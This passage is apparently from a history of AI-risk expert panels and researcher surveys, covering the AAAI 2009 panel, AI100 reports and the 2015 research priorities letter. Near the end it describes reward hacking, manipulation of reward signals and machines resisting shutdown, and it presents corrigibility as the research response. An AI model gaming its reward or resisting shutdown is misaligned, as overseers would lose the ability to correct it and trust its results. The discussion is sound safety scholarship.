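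The argument also depends on experts being comfortable, and many are not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys accepts that if nobody in AI were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, but says researchers' answers show that some are. AI Impacts claims only that the answers remove an excuse for not looking into the question, not that they are reliable forecasts.

AI Impacts checked whether the results of its 2023 survey could be explained by worried people being keener to respond. It looked only at researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people with a special interest in the subject. But the match also casts some doubt on the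 figure, because 5 per cent may be what people write when they have no idea but don't want to say zero.

### Replies to the AAAI panel

Members of LessWrong, many of whom took the danger seriously, noticed the interim report only in 2010. One member quoted its sentences about scepticism and scientists' comfort, and complained of finding nothing from the panel to justify its position. The complaint was correct, since the chairs had left out the reasons they wanted scientists to share. But the quotation was slightly unfair because it skipped the sentences in between, where the chairs asked for more research.

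Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, made the same complaint about the worried side. He wrote an essay about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", its view that such machines would very probably destroy humanity unless someone first found a way to guarantee that they were safe. He accepted that there were risks. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the stronger claim, so readers had to construct one themselves.

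Both complaints were reasonable, but the two sides did not need equally strong arguments. Showing that the danger might be above a threshold such as 0.5 per cent is enough to justify some research. To justify comfort, the AAAI panel's chairs would have had to show that the danger was below that threshold, and they did not try. The Singularity Institute claimed that the danger was much higher than 0.5 per cent, so it needed a much better argument than is needed to justify research.

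Two people replied to the panel in short comments published with AAAI's 2012 chapter. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the interim report reflected the "disappointment and frustration" of a field that had long waited for a breakthrough. He wrote that without one, people were bound to think of AI narrowly. He thought a breakthrough might come from the study of the brain, and mentioned deep learning as a method that had already grown out of such findings.

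Arel's explanation fits the chairs' own remark that AI researchers found progress somewhat disappointing, though disappointed people can still be right. He also proposed assuming that human-level machines are plausible and asking what would follow. He wanted to know how long people would have before they could no longer control how such machines developed, whether anyone could keep the technology away from enemies, and how a machine would behave if it had human-level intelligence without being like a human. Arel admitted that nobody could yet give full answers, but warned that simply dismissing such possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Much of this was already in AAAI's terms of reference, so he was partly asking the panel to do what its convener had asked.

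Vinge, who had introduced the modern term "singularity", listed points he agreed with rather than objections. One was that AI research was only part of a much larger effort, since people in almost every field wanted better computing, communication and automation. Another was that it was important to improve the software and hardware people use to collaborate. He considered this, along with continued discussion, the best way to secure a good outcome.

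Vinge also thought that the singularity was very different from climate change, because people discussing it were only partly concerned with avoiding disaster. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons. Bengio later made the same comparison and came to a gloomier conclusion. People did join in, as Vinge expected, but many of them are working to make the machines more capable, which does not make the machines easier to control.

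The best defence of the panel is in its interim report. The chairs called the radical outcomes unlikely, not impossible, and still asked for research. They also wanted researchers to prepare for criminal uses of AI before there was any evidence of them. AI was advancing slowly in 2009, and its researchers did not face the urgency that biologists had faced in 1975. A modest amount of research is a sensible response to a danger that seems remote and that nobody has defined properly. This defence applies to everything in the report except its advice to reassure the public, which was premature.

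A later survey supports the members who asked for a better definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers that covered what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty. A researcher with those views would call an intelligence explosion unlikely if it had to happen in two years and likely if it could take thirty. Scepticism was still common seven years after the panel met. When asked directly about the argument for an intelligence explosion, half of the respondents thought it was probably wrong, 21 per cent were about evenly balanced, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right.

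### Where expert opinion stands in 2026

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that they polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were concerned about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Superintelligent AI would be hard to ignore now, and several groups have asked experts about it.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the longest-running survey. Researchers answered its fourth round in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. An article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details and also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and one by the Pew Research Center. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports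 a three-round Delphi study. The newest poll is by Cybernews, an online publication, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports its results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues | Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
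| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 international AI experts | Chance that each of 24 risks leads to catastrophe within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| More than 4,000 researchers | AI researchers | Their main concern, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| Pew, 2025 | AI experts in the United States | AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% expected it to be positive |
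| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible |

The AI Impacts question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects people to survive but be permanently powerless under machines should give a high answer, so the result is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

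The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a little over a year later. This probably exaggerates the change. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5 to 10. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question, and 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 per cent. If a couple of dozen of them had answered 5 instead, the median would have fallen below 10.

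AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Still, the sample is far better than an audience of volunteers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, whose mean answer before it started was 50.5 per cent.

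The survey gives little support to the view that the danger is too distant to act on. In 2016, researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, the estimate had moved to 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, given that a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. It would be unwise to base a policy on either answer if a change of wording moves the date by 56 years.

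Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. These criteria cover very different events. Hurricane Katrina, for example, cost more than $100 billion but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that respondents may have had different kinds of harm in mind. So when the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, many of them may have been thinking of economic losses rather than mass deaths. They also put false information among the five most severe risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks, so they did not treat present harms and future disasters as competing concerns.

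In the survey of more than 4,000 researchers, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This need not contradict the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something she expects to see next year. The AI Impacts respondents answered in much the same way. When they considered the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey and so is not a neutral source, says that only 4 per cent of the people contacted for the larger survey took part.

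The most widely supported position is that the danger deserves study. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents disagreed about whether to slow AI development. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

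## Why did the reports have so little effect?

The reports had little effect mainly because they recommended no specific action to any specific person or organization. Several were also short, late or unpublished, and many AI researchers saw no need to hurry. There is less evidence for the suspicion that researchers played down the dangers to protect their grants.

### Citations, money and memory

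A report might change what people read, what they fund, what governments require, or what the next panel already knows. The early panels had little effect on most of these, though more than their citation counts suggest.

The 1973 Delphi study by Firschein and colleagues is the extreme case, with only one citation in the ACM Digital Library in 2016. A citation database can count a reference only if it holds the citing work, has the reference list in machine-readable form, and matches the entry to the right paper. A database that covered only computing papers would miss citations in books, government and company reports, and journals in other fields. It could also miss a citation because of a typing error, such as the one in an October 1973 newsletter article about the study, which lists the first author as "Firscheim". Citation counts also exclude teaching, so they would not show whether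 Donald Michie carried out his plan to assign the study to students at Edinburgh.

The readership of AAAI's interim report is harder to measure because the text is available on AAAI's website, on Eric Horvitz's website, and as a chapter in a 2012 book. People kept referring to it. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, an opinion piece, quotes its sentence about the low likelihood of radical outcomes and names Ray Kurzweil as another calming voice, although the panel's chairs had presented his views as radical and frightening. Thorstad (2024) opens by saying that AAAI "recently" convened the panel, which had met fifteen years earlier. But people can cite a report as evidence of expert opinion without following any of its advice.

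Funding and policy are better tests of the reports' influence. Powell's history of the 1972 meeting mentions no law, regulation or research grant that resulted from it. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone 2018) mentions none that came directly from the AAAI panel, on which Grosz and Stone both served. They wrote much more about the influence of the 2016 report from AI100, Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford. The New York Times, the BBC and others covered it, it helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy. Grosz and Stone had a reason to list the successes of AI100, their own project, but they would have had the same reason to list any from the AAAI panel.

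The panels also seem to have known little about each other. AAAI's terms of reference mention I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Isaac Asimov, and its interim report adds Kurzweil and the biologists of 1975. Neither mentions an earlier panel of AI researchers. Margaret Boden could have told her colleagues about Robert Trappl's 1983 meeting, because she had written a paper for it.

Powell found only one mention of the Villa Serbelloni meeting in earlier histories, the inaccurate one in Boden's 2016 book. She partly blames how people have written the history of AI. Insiders wrote the first accounts, which celebrated the field's pioneers, while later historians focused on Joseph Weizenbaum as a lone critic. A meeting where the pioneers themselves drew up a list of dangers did not fit either story.

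### Nobody had to act

Two reports from the 1970s that did change something are useful for comparison.

| Report | Who received it | What they controlled | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' statement, 1975 | US National Institutes of Health | Most grants in the field | Guidelines in 1976 |
| James Lighthill's survey of AI, 1972 | Britain's Science Research Council | Most science grants at British universities | Less money for research like Michie's |
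| Villa Serbelloni conclusion, 1972 | Rockefeller Foundation | Its own charitable grants | No further work by the group |
| Delphi study, 1973 | Readers of the conference proceedings | Their own research | No known change |
| AAAI interim report, 2009 | Anyone who visited AAAI's website | Their own research | No known change in law or funding |

Lighthill's survey is the closest comparison, because it covered the same field in the same year as the Villa Serbelloni meeting. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with the council's problem, a growing number of applications. He was an outsider working alone, so a report on AI could evidently have an effect without a distinguished panel or a long study, provided somebody needed it to make a decision. The council seems to have steered Lighthill from the start, so his report may have justified a decision the council already favoured,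 but even this kind of influence requires a reader with a decision to make.

Horvitz does not seem to have intended the 2008–09 AAAI panel mainly to influence a government. Grosz and Stone write that he intended it as "a largely field-internal reflection". In AAAI's interim report, the chairs called for effort "as a community of AI scientists" and recommended new research investments without saying who should pay for them. AAAI had written for a particular agency before, in a 1994 report to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. AAAI's website lists that report under "Past Policy Reports" and lists the 2008–09 panel separately.

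This explanation fits the Villa Serbelloni meeting less well. The Rockefeller Foundation received the signed conclusion and had money to spend. But the conclusion was that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, which gave the foundation no reason to fund anything.

The documents show that the AI panels did not name anyone who should act. The claim that naming someone would have helped is an inference, but the comparison with Lighthill supports it fairly strongly.

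### Short, late or unpublished

Cordell Green's outline of the dangers discussed at Villa Serbelloni lay in an archive until Powell used it in an article in 2023, 51 years after the meeting. Until then, only people who had been there or knew someone who had could act on it. AAAI's final report apparently never came out. This mattered especially because the chairs had described the interim report as a "high-level summarization of several findings", so readers could reasonably expect the reasons for those findings to come later.

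Other work from the period did reach the public. Michie published his poll in *Nature* in February 1973, including the answers about machines taking over. The Delphi study filled sixteen pages of the conference proceedings, and Trappl turned his meeting into a book. But publication clearly wasn't enough, since Michie still could not arrange a second conference.

The biologists' statement had more effect because it was more specific. A biologist could look up the precautions she needed for a piece of monkey DNA. AAAI's chairs wrote of the promise of "redoubling" research on privacy, but they did not say how much research there was, who should do more, or how anyone would know when they had done enough. Brevity does not explain the difference, since the biologists' statement was only four pages long.

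A panel's report may also attract less attention than a book by one person with a strong opinion. In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which criticised AI researchers for failing to question their effect on humanity. John McCarthy and Michie, who had both been at Villa Serbelloni and signed its mild joint conclusion in 1972, each reviewed the book, and Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". One case doesn't prove much, but a careful statement that ten people were willing to sign seems likely to provoke fewer replies than a book like Weizenbaum's.

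### The conclusions asked for nothing urgent

This explanation fits the AAAI panel best. Its members saw no great urgency, and the interim report suggested telling people that radical outcomes were unlikely. A minister who believed this would have had good reason to work on other problems. If the panel's main purpose was to reassure people, the lack of a government response was partly a success.

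The explanation that the reports were too mild fits the Villa Serbelloni group fairly well, because its signed conclusion was much milder than its discussions. But it doesn't fit Michie's poll, where about half of the answers on takeover by machines were alarming and had no visible effect on what anyone did. Bill Joy's 2000 essay was far more alarming than any panel's report and made him famous as a pessimist, but the research he wanted to stop continued.

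Alarming conclusions can therefore have as little effect as reassuring ones. A reader frightened by a poll still needs to know what to do about it, and Michie, who did not know himself, wanted money to find out.

### Money, staff and a disappointing field

Michie requested a modest £4,000 for his follow-up study in 1973, enough to pay one person for about 317 days at Lighthill's rate of £12.60 a day. Money was only part of the problem, since most of Michie's colleagues were not interested.

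There is no similar evidence about the AAAI panel's budget. But when Horvitz planned AI100 in 2014, he gave its standing committee several jobs that nobody seems to have had after Asilomar. The committee would communicate the findings to relevant people and organisations, remain available to discuss them, and be able to order special studies between the regular ones. Stanford would also keep a public archive of reports and deliberations. These plans look like fixes for the AAAI panel's weaknesses, although Horvitz did not describe them that way.

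Slow progress in AI is a better documented explanation for the AAAI panel, because its chairs called the pace somewhat disappointing. In later slides, Selman said that many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He wrote that Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself in 2005, had driven around "blind". He also cited deep learning, large amounts of data from the public, and unprecedented commercial interest in the field, but did not credit the panel's report. The slides give only one man's view, but Selman had co-chaired the panel and would probably have mentioned its report if he thought it had changed many minds.

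Trappl's 1983 meeting is the exception, because governments and investors were putting large sums into AI at the time, yet his book still had no visible influence on the AAAI panel's work. Further progress in AI did not bring agreement on what to do, either. Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this".

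### Narrow membership

The panels lacked outsiders, as critics in 1972 and 2009, including Wallach and Allen, pointed out, but this does not explain why people ignored the reports. The biologists of 1975 were almost as narrow a group, and Lighthill represented only himself, yet people did not ignore them.

The public may not have noticed the reports. New Scientist's report on the AAAI panel (Campbell 2009, in *Smart machines*) described the panel as a group of "AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars", which made it sound broader than it was.

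The choice of members probably did more harm to what the panels wrote. A civil servant at Villa Serbelloni might have asked which ministry was supposed to monitor the databases, and an economist at Asilomar might have insisted on a section about jobs. This is a guess, since nobody repeated a panel with different members.

### Fear for grants

Powell attributes the Villa Serbelloni group's caution to worries about funding. That explanation fits Michie much better than his colleagues, most of whom did not depend on British grants.

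In the AAAI panel's case, the fear people put in writing was of public hostility. In his 2014 plan, Horvitz asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". AI100's first report, which Grosz and Stone quote, warned that badly informed regulation "would be a tragic mistake". Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' meeting, told the New York Times in 2009 that scientists should talk to the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

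These statements make it plausible that some members wanted the interim report to sound calm, but they don't show that anyone removed a warning from it to protect research funding. Fear of public alarm also gave the panel a reason to publish a full and convincing report quickly, which it did not do.

### How the press reported the panel in 2009

IJCAI's programme allotted one hour to the panel's first public session, on 15 July 2009, or at most ten minutes for each of the six speakers. John Markoff's article appeared in the New York Times on 25 July and MacGregor Campbell's in New Scientist two days later, both before the chairs had published anything. The three accounts differ a good deal.

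| Subject | New York Times | New Scientist | Interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of the researchers | "Impressed and alarmed" | Concerned enough to spend a year discussing the risks | Enthusiastic and optimistic |
| Limits on research | The researchers are debating them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human-level AI | A long way off | Possible in principle, in 20 to 1,000 years | No estimate |
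| Intelligence explosion | Members "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligence | Possible in theory, but most members doubt it in the foreseeable future | "Overall skepticism" |
| Criminal use of AI | A particular focus | A more realistic concern than the singularity | Research needed before there is evidence of it |
| Jobs | A legitimate concern | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

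Markoff's headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and the caption under a photograph of a robot was "Servant now, master later?" He reported the scepticism about superintelligence in his sixth paragraph. Anyone who read only the beginning would have thought that leading AI researchers feared their own machines and were considering restrictions on their work.

Markoff had some basis for this. AAAI's terms of reference included guidelines for research, and Horvitz had mentioned high-security laboratories to him. David McAllester's later email about the wording also suggests that some members may have been more worried in conversation than the chairs were in print. But "alarmed" does not fit a panel whose chairs reported "deep enthusiasm and optimism", and debating limits on research was at most a small part of its work.

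Campbell's article is closer to the interim report and in some ways more useful. According to Campbell, the members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years (2029) to 1,000. Most doubted there would be a runaway chain reaction in the foreseeable future because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Thomas Dietterich added that much AI research aimed at systems good at one narrow task.

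The interim report contains neither the range of dates nor this argument. Without them, "overall skepticism" sounds like a judgement about whether an intelligence explosion could ever happen. Campbell's version is about the near future and depends on which projects existed in 2009, so a reader could tell what would make it out of date. The chairs had wanted scientists to tell the public why they were comfortable, and a magazine explained those reasons better than the chairs did.

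Campbell also repeated the panel's most practical warning, that a smartphone virus might secretly read the owner's messages, email and bank details, then impersonate her with little help from the thieves. Tom Mitchell thought AI researchers could build such a virus, and said of organised criminals, "If we could do it, they could." Campbell was wrong to report that AI researchers had convened a panel on these questions "for the first time", which shows how thoroughly people had forgotten the earlier meetings.

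Two readers of the New York Times article came to different conclusions about the panel. A commenter on Slashdot (2009), a website for technology enthusiasts, thought it was too worried about superhuman machines, and wrote that a computer scientist who worried about AI taking over no longer deserved the name. A blogger, JGF (2009), in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, at first concluded that the panel had ignored such machines and discussed near-term problems, and wrote that the meeting "doesn't sound terribly interesting". On 8 August he found AAAI's description of the panel's task, which he thought more ambitious than Markoff's article had suggested, and wrote that he was impressed.

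A comment on JGF's post announced that the chairs' summary was now on AAAI's website. Until then, for about the first two weeks of public interest, people had to rely on journalists to learn what the panel had found. The interim report contained no dates, no vote and no demand, so newspapers had little reason to return to the subject. If AAAI had published the text first, journalists could have quoted it and critics could have checked the news stories against it. It is much less certain that this would have led to any action.

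### Did the panels work more slowly?

The best objection to this argument is that a panel may have its effect by changing its members, who then teach, advise and set up institutions. The results may take years to appear and may never lead anyone to cite the report.

There is good evidence that the AAAI panel led to AI100. Grosz and Stone, who were in a position to know, write that the panel's findings and the "many positive responses" to it led Horvitz to design the new study. But Horvitz had also commissioned the panel, so its influence depended mainly on one determined person. AI100 also partly dropped the question about loss of control. Its first report concentrated on specialised systems in daily life, and two years later Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction".

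The case is weaker for Villa Serbelloni. Powell concludes that the researchers she studied influenced later generations, but she does not name a later panel that drew on their work. Her best example of slow influence is Shirley Williams, a British politician whom Michie invited to a conference he was planning in Greece. The conference never took place, but Michie kept her involved in his work on machine intelligence, and she eventually joined the board of the Turing Institute, the AI laboratory he set up in Glasgow in 1983. Michie did bring a politician into the field, but this doesn't show that the dangers on Green's list affected the laboratory's work.

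When a panel's influence comes through its members rather than a good written report, others also cannot easily check or build on what the members learned. Seven members of AAAI's later presidential panel on AI research (Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe) had served on the 2008–09 panel, but the introduction to the later panel's report (AAAI, 2025) doesn't mention the earlier panel.

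## What followed from the panels after 2014?

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 led directly to a long-running study at Stanford, and in 2015 researchers who wanted more work on AI safety could cite it as a respectable precedent. No later panel or study is known to have grown out of the 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni. Most later assessments were bigger than the early panels, and some recorded disagreement better, but they had no more power to make anyone act.

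### Horvitz's hundred-year study

Horvitz took his plan for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) to colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. He wanted a university because he thought it would be the most stable host. AAAI changes its president every couple of years, and Horvitz's term ended in 2009, which may partly explain why nobody finished the panel's final report.

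AI100 recruits a new panel every five years, so later panels can revise earlier conclusions, and its archive should let each panel read what earlier ones thought and why. In 2009, the AAAI panel's members judged large-scale loss of control unlikely and then dispersed, so any who later changed their minds had no occasion to say so together. They also had no such archive to consult, and Cordell Green's 1972 outline was still among Michie's papers.

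A standing committee oversees the study between reports. AI100 describes the committee as a rotating group from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields. Its chair in 2026 is Sheila McIlraith, who served on the 2008–09 panel.

Horvitz suggested eighteen topics, including how well people had predicted AI's advances in the past, which a series of reports can answer partly from its own record. On loss of control, another of the topics, he wrote that people's anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest ways to make them less likely. The AAAI panel's advice to reassure the public had left less room for the possibility that these fears were justified.

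But the committee can also narrow what a panel studies, and it did so the first time.

### AI100's reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

For the 2016 report, the committee chose the theme of AI and life in 2030 and limited it to a typical North American city. This scope excluded military uses, though the committee said it did not mean to play down their importance. The panel then picked eight areas of daily life, which included transport, healthcare and entertainment but not loss of control.

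The 2016 panel was more varied than AAAI's 2008–09 panel. Its seventeen members included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. Five of them (Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes, Stone and Tambe) had been on the earlier panel, and so had four of the seven committee members.

AI100's panel commented briefly on long-term risk. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon. The AAAI panel's chairs had given less of a reason than that. AI100's reason is a fair basis for doubting one kind of takeover in the near future, but people can also lose control of a machine without long-term goals, as the factory owner in Norbert Wiener's example did.

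Elsewhere the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Nobody could tell from the machines of 2016 what was possible. A race of robots is also easier to dismiss than the machine I. J. Good described, which could be a program running in a data centre.

In the acknowledgements, the panel thanked Barbara Grosz, the committee's chair, for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees". People evidently argued over the text, but the panel did not say there what they argued about.

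The second panel, under the computer scientist Michael Littman, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Its members wrote that losing meaningful control of AI becomes more worrying as systems grow more capable and society builds them into its infrastructure. They gave this only a few lines, and spent most of their chapter on dangers on present ones such as disinformation and discrimination. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* presented the report in the same spirit, as a call to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse. (Stanford HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which runs the study.)

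The third report, AI100's *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired a panel of twelve (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). They answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). As Horvitz had intended when he designed the study, one panel was checking another's answers to the same questions.

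Smith lists among the 2026 panel's main conclusions that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In 2009 the AAAI panel's chairs had described fears about loss of control as popularised in science fiction, and in 2016 AI100's panel had called frightening portrayals of AI fictional. The 2026 panel also said that existing ethical concerns needed more attention, so it did not rank the new risks above the old ones.

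The panel also concluded that AI affects billions of people who have had little say in how companies develop it. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the panel wanted people to treat AI's direction as a collective decision, not as fate. According to Infobae, Pew found that 17 per cent of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56 per cent of experts. Given that gap, the panel's twelve experts are poorly placed to speak for the public, even if they can report that it was left out.

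The weakness of a five-year cycle is that it is slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the second report, and AI100's next full assessment came four years later. The 2026 panel told readers that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". People at AI100 conceived one remedy, an annual collection of data on AI that is now independent. Its ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). An index can record every year how fast models improve or how much companies invest, but people still have to judge whether the figures are a reason to worry.

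### Why researchers had changed their minds by 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". There, AI researchers from universities and companies met with people from outside the field who had been warning about superintelligence.

Bart Selman probably gave his talk on the intelligence explosion there, since the institute hosts his slides and he dated the change of mood to five years after the AAAI panel. He attributed the change mainly to machines learning to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that assumed someone would describe the program's surroundings to it. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup if a person typed in where the cup, the table and the door were, but a robot with a camera could not find the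 cup.

Once perception began to work, older methods could use its output. Selman described RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for robots. Its robots learned from video to recognise what people were doing, predicted what they would do next, and used existing planning techniques to assemble sequences of hundreds of actions. He expected that combining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer". This is a reason to expect sudden progress, because one missing part can hold back many others that already work.

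He also took deep learning as support for Hans Moravec's view that hardware was the main thing holding AI back. The core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. John Holland had argued the opposite of Moravec's view at Stanford in 2000, saying that software was improving much more slowly than hardware. Deep learning partly avoided Holland's objection, because the same basic method worked better with more computing power and data.

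Selman acknowledged that hard problems remained, and he listed common sense among the important unknowns. He gave the example "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, because a foam ball would bounce off. A program of 2015 could not reliably work that out.

Selman's reasons all concerned how soon intelligent machines might arrive, and none was a new argument that they would be dangerous. Researchers who had been comfortable because human-level AI seemed far away now had less reason to be, even if their other views hadn't changed. The size of the change in opinion is unknown, because Selman wrote of a "good fraction" of researchers without giving a figure, and nobody had put the same question to the field in 2009.

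### The open letter and the research priorities

People at the conference helped draft a list of research topics, and the institute published an open letter supporting it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reports over 8,000 signatures on the letter. AAAI first published the paper in its magazine in 2015.

Unlike the biologists' letter of 1974, the 2015 letter called for more research without calling on anyone to stop their work. AI researchers therefore had to give up very little to sign it, which helps explain why so many did. The letter was also easier to act on, since a donor could fund the research.

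Russell and colleagues sorted the research they wanted for safer systems into four kinds. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate all of them, though they used it only for the second:

- **Verification** asks whether the engineers built the system right. They might prove that the robot never drives off the top of a staircase.
- **Validity** asks whether they built the right system. A robot told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again.
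- **Security** asks whether an outsider can tamper with it, for instance by taking over its camera.
- **Control** asks whether people can still correct the robot after it has started.

The example of a robot rewarded for collecting dirt illustrates the problem Wiener raised in 1960. If a room contains 10 grams of dirt and the robot collects it, dumps it and collects it again, it scores 20 grams, though the floor is no cleaner than after one pass. Proving that the robot meets its specification does not help, because the specification is wrong. Russell and colleagues suggested rewarding a clean floor instead, but pointed out that nobody can prove a specification matches what people want, since nobody has written down what people want in a form a proof could use.

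Verification becomes harder when machines can improve themselves. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design their successors. As a precaution, a machine might try to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable before switching it on. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable. Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this problem.

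A machine that is switched off cannot finish its task, so a machine that chooses actions to finish its task may act to avoid being switched off. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power. Russell and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not resist being turned off, and wanted research on how to design them. They also warned that a very capable machine might manipulate the signal that rewards it, a problem McCarthy had described in his 1972 letter. They do not cite the letter and are very unlikely to have known about it.

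They argued that all this work was justified if the chance of building such machines was more than negligible, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about his own subject, but it is weak evidence about AI because people remember the mistaken dismissals and forget the correct ones. The insurance argument doesn't depend on the story, but it does require the research to reduce the risk, in the way that insurance reliably pays for a burnt house.

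### What the priorities paper took from the AAAI panel

Russell and colleagues called their paper a "natural continuation" of the AAAI panel and similar efforts. They thanked four of the panel's members (Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman), among others, for feedback. They also quoted the interim report at length in their section on long-term control. The quotation begins with the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and, after an ellipsis, continues with its recommendation for more research.

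Russell and colleagues left out the part of the interim report that extended the panel's scepticism to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", even though that was the subject of the section where they placed the quotation. In 2010, a LessWrong member had done the opposite, quoting the scepticism but leaving out the call for research.

The panel seems to have served more as a precedent than as a source of ideas. Russell and colleagues cited it three times, for its motives, its existence and the passage on research. For the technical problems of controlling very capable machines, they relied repeatedly on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and on papers from MIRI. Neither the book nor the papers came from academic AI. Citing a panel that AAAI itself had chosen may have helped make these ideas acceptable to AI researchers and answer the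 charge that the agenda was "anti-AI".

Russell and colleagues cited Nils Nilsson's 1984 article on employment and income among their sources on AI's economic effects. The article is a version of the paper Nilsson wrote for Robert Trappl's earlier meeting in Austria.

### The grants

Within days, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research of the kind the letter described. Nearly 300 teams applied for funding. In July 2015 the institute announced grants to 37 of them, worth about $7 million in total, or about $190,000 per team on average. The Open Philanthropy Project contributed part of the money.

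The recipients included Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman from the AAAI panel, as well as Wendell Wallach, who had complained in 2009 that the panel had nobody from machine ethics.

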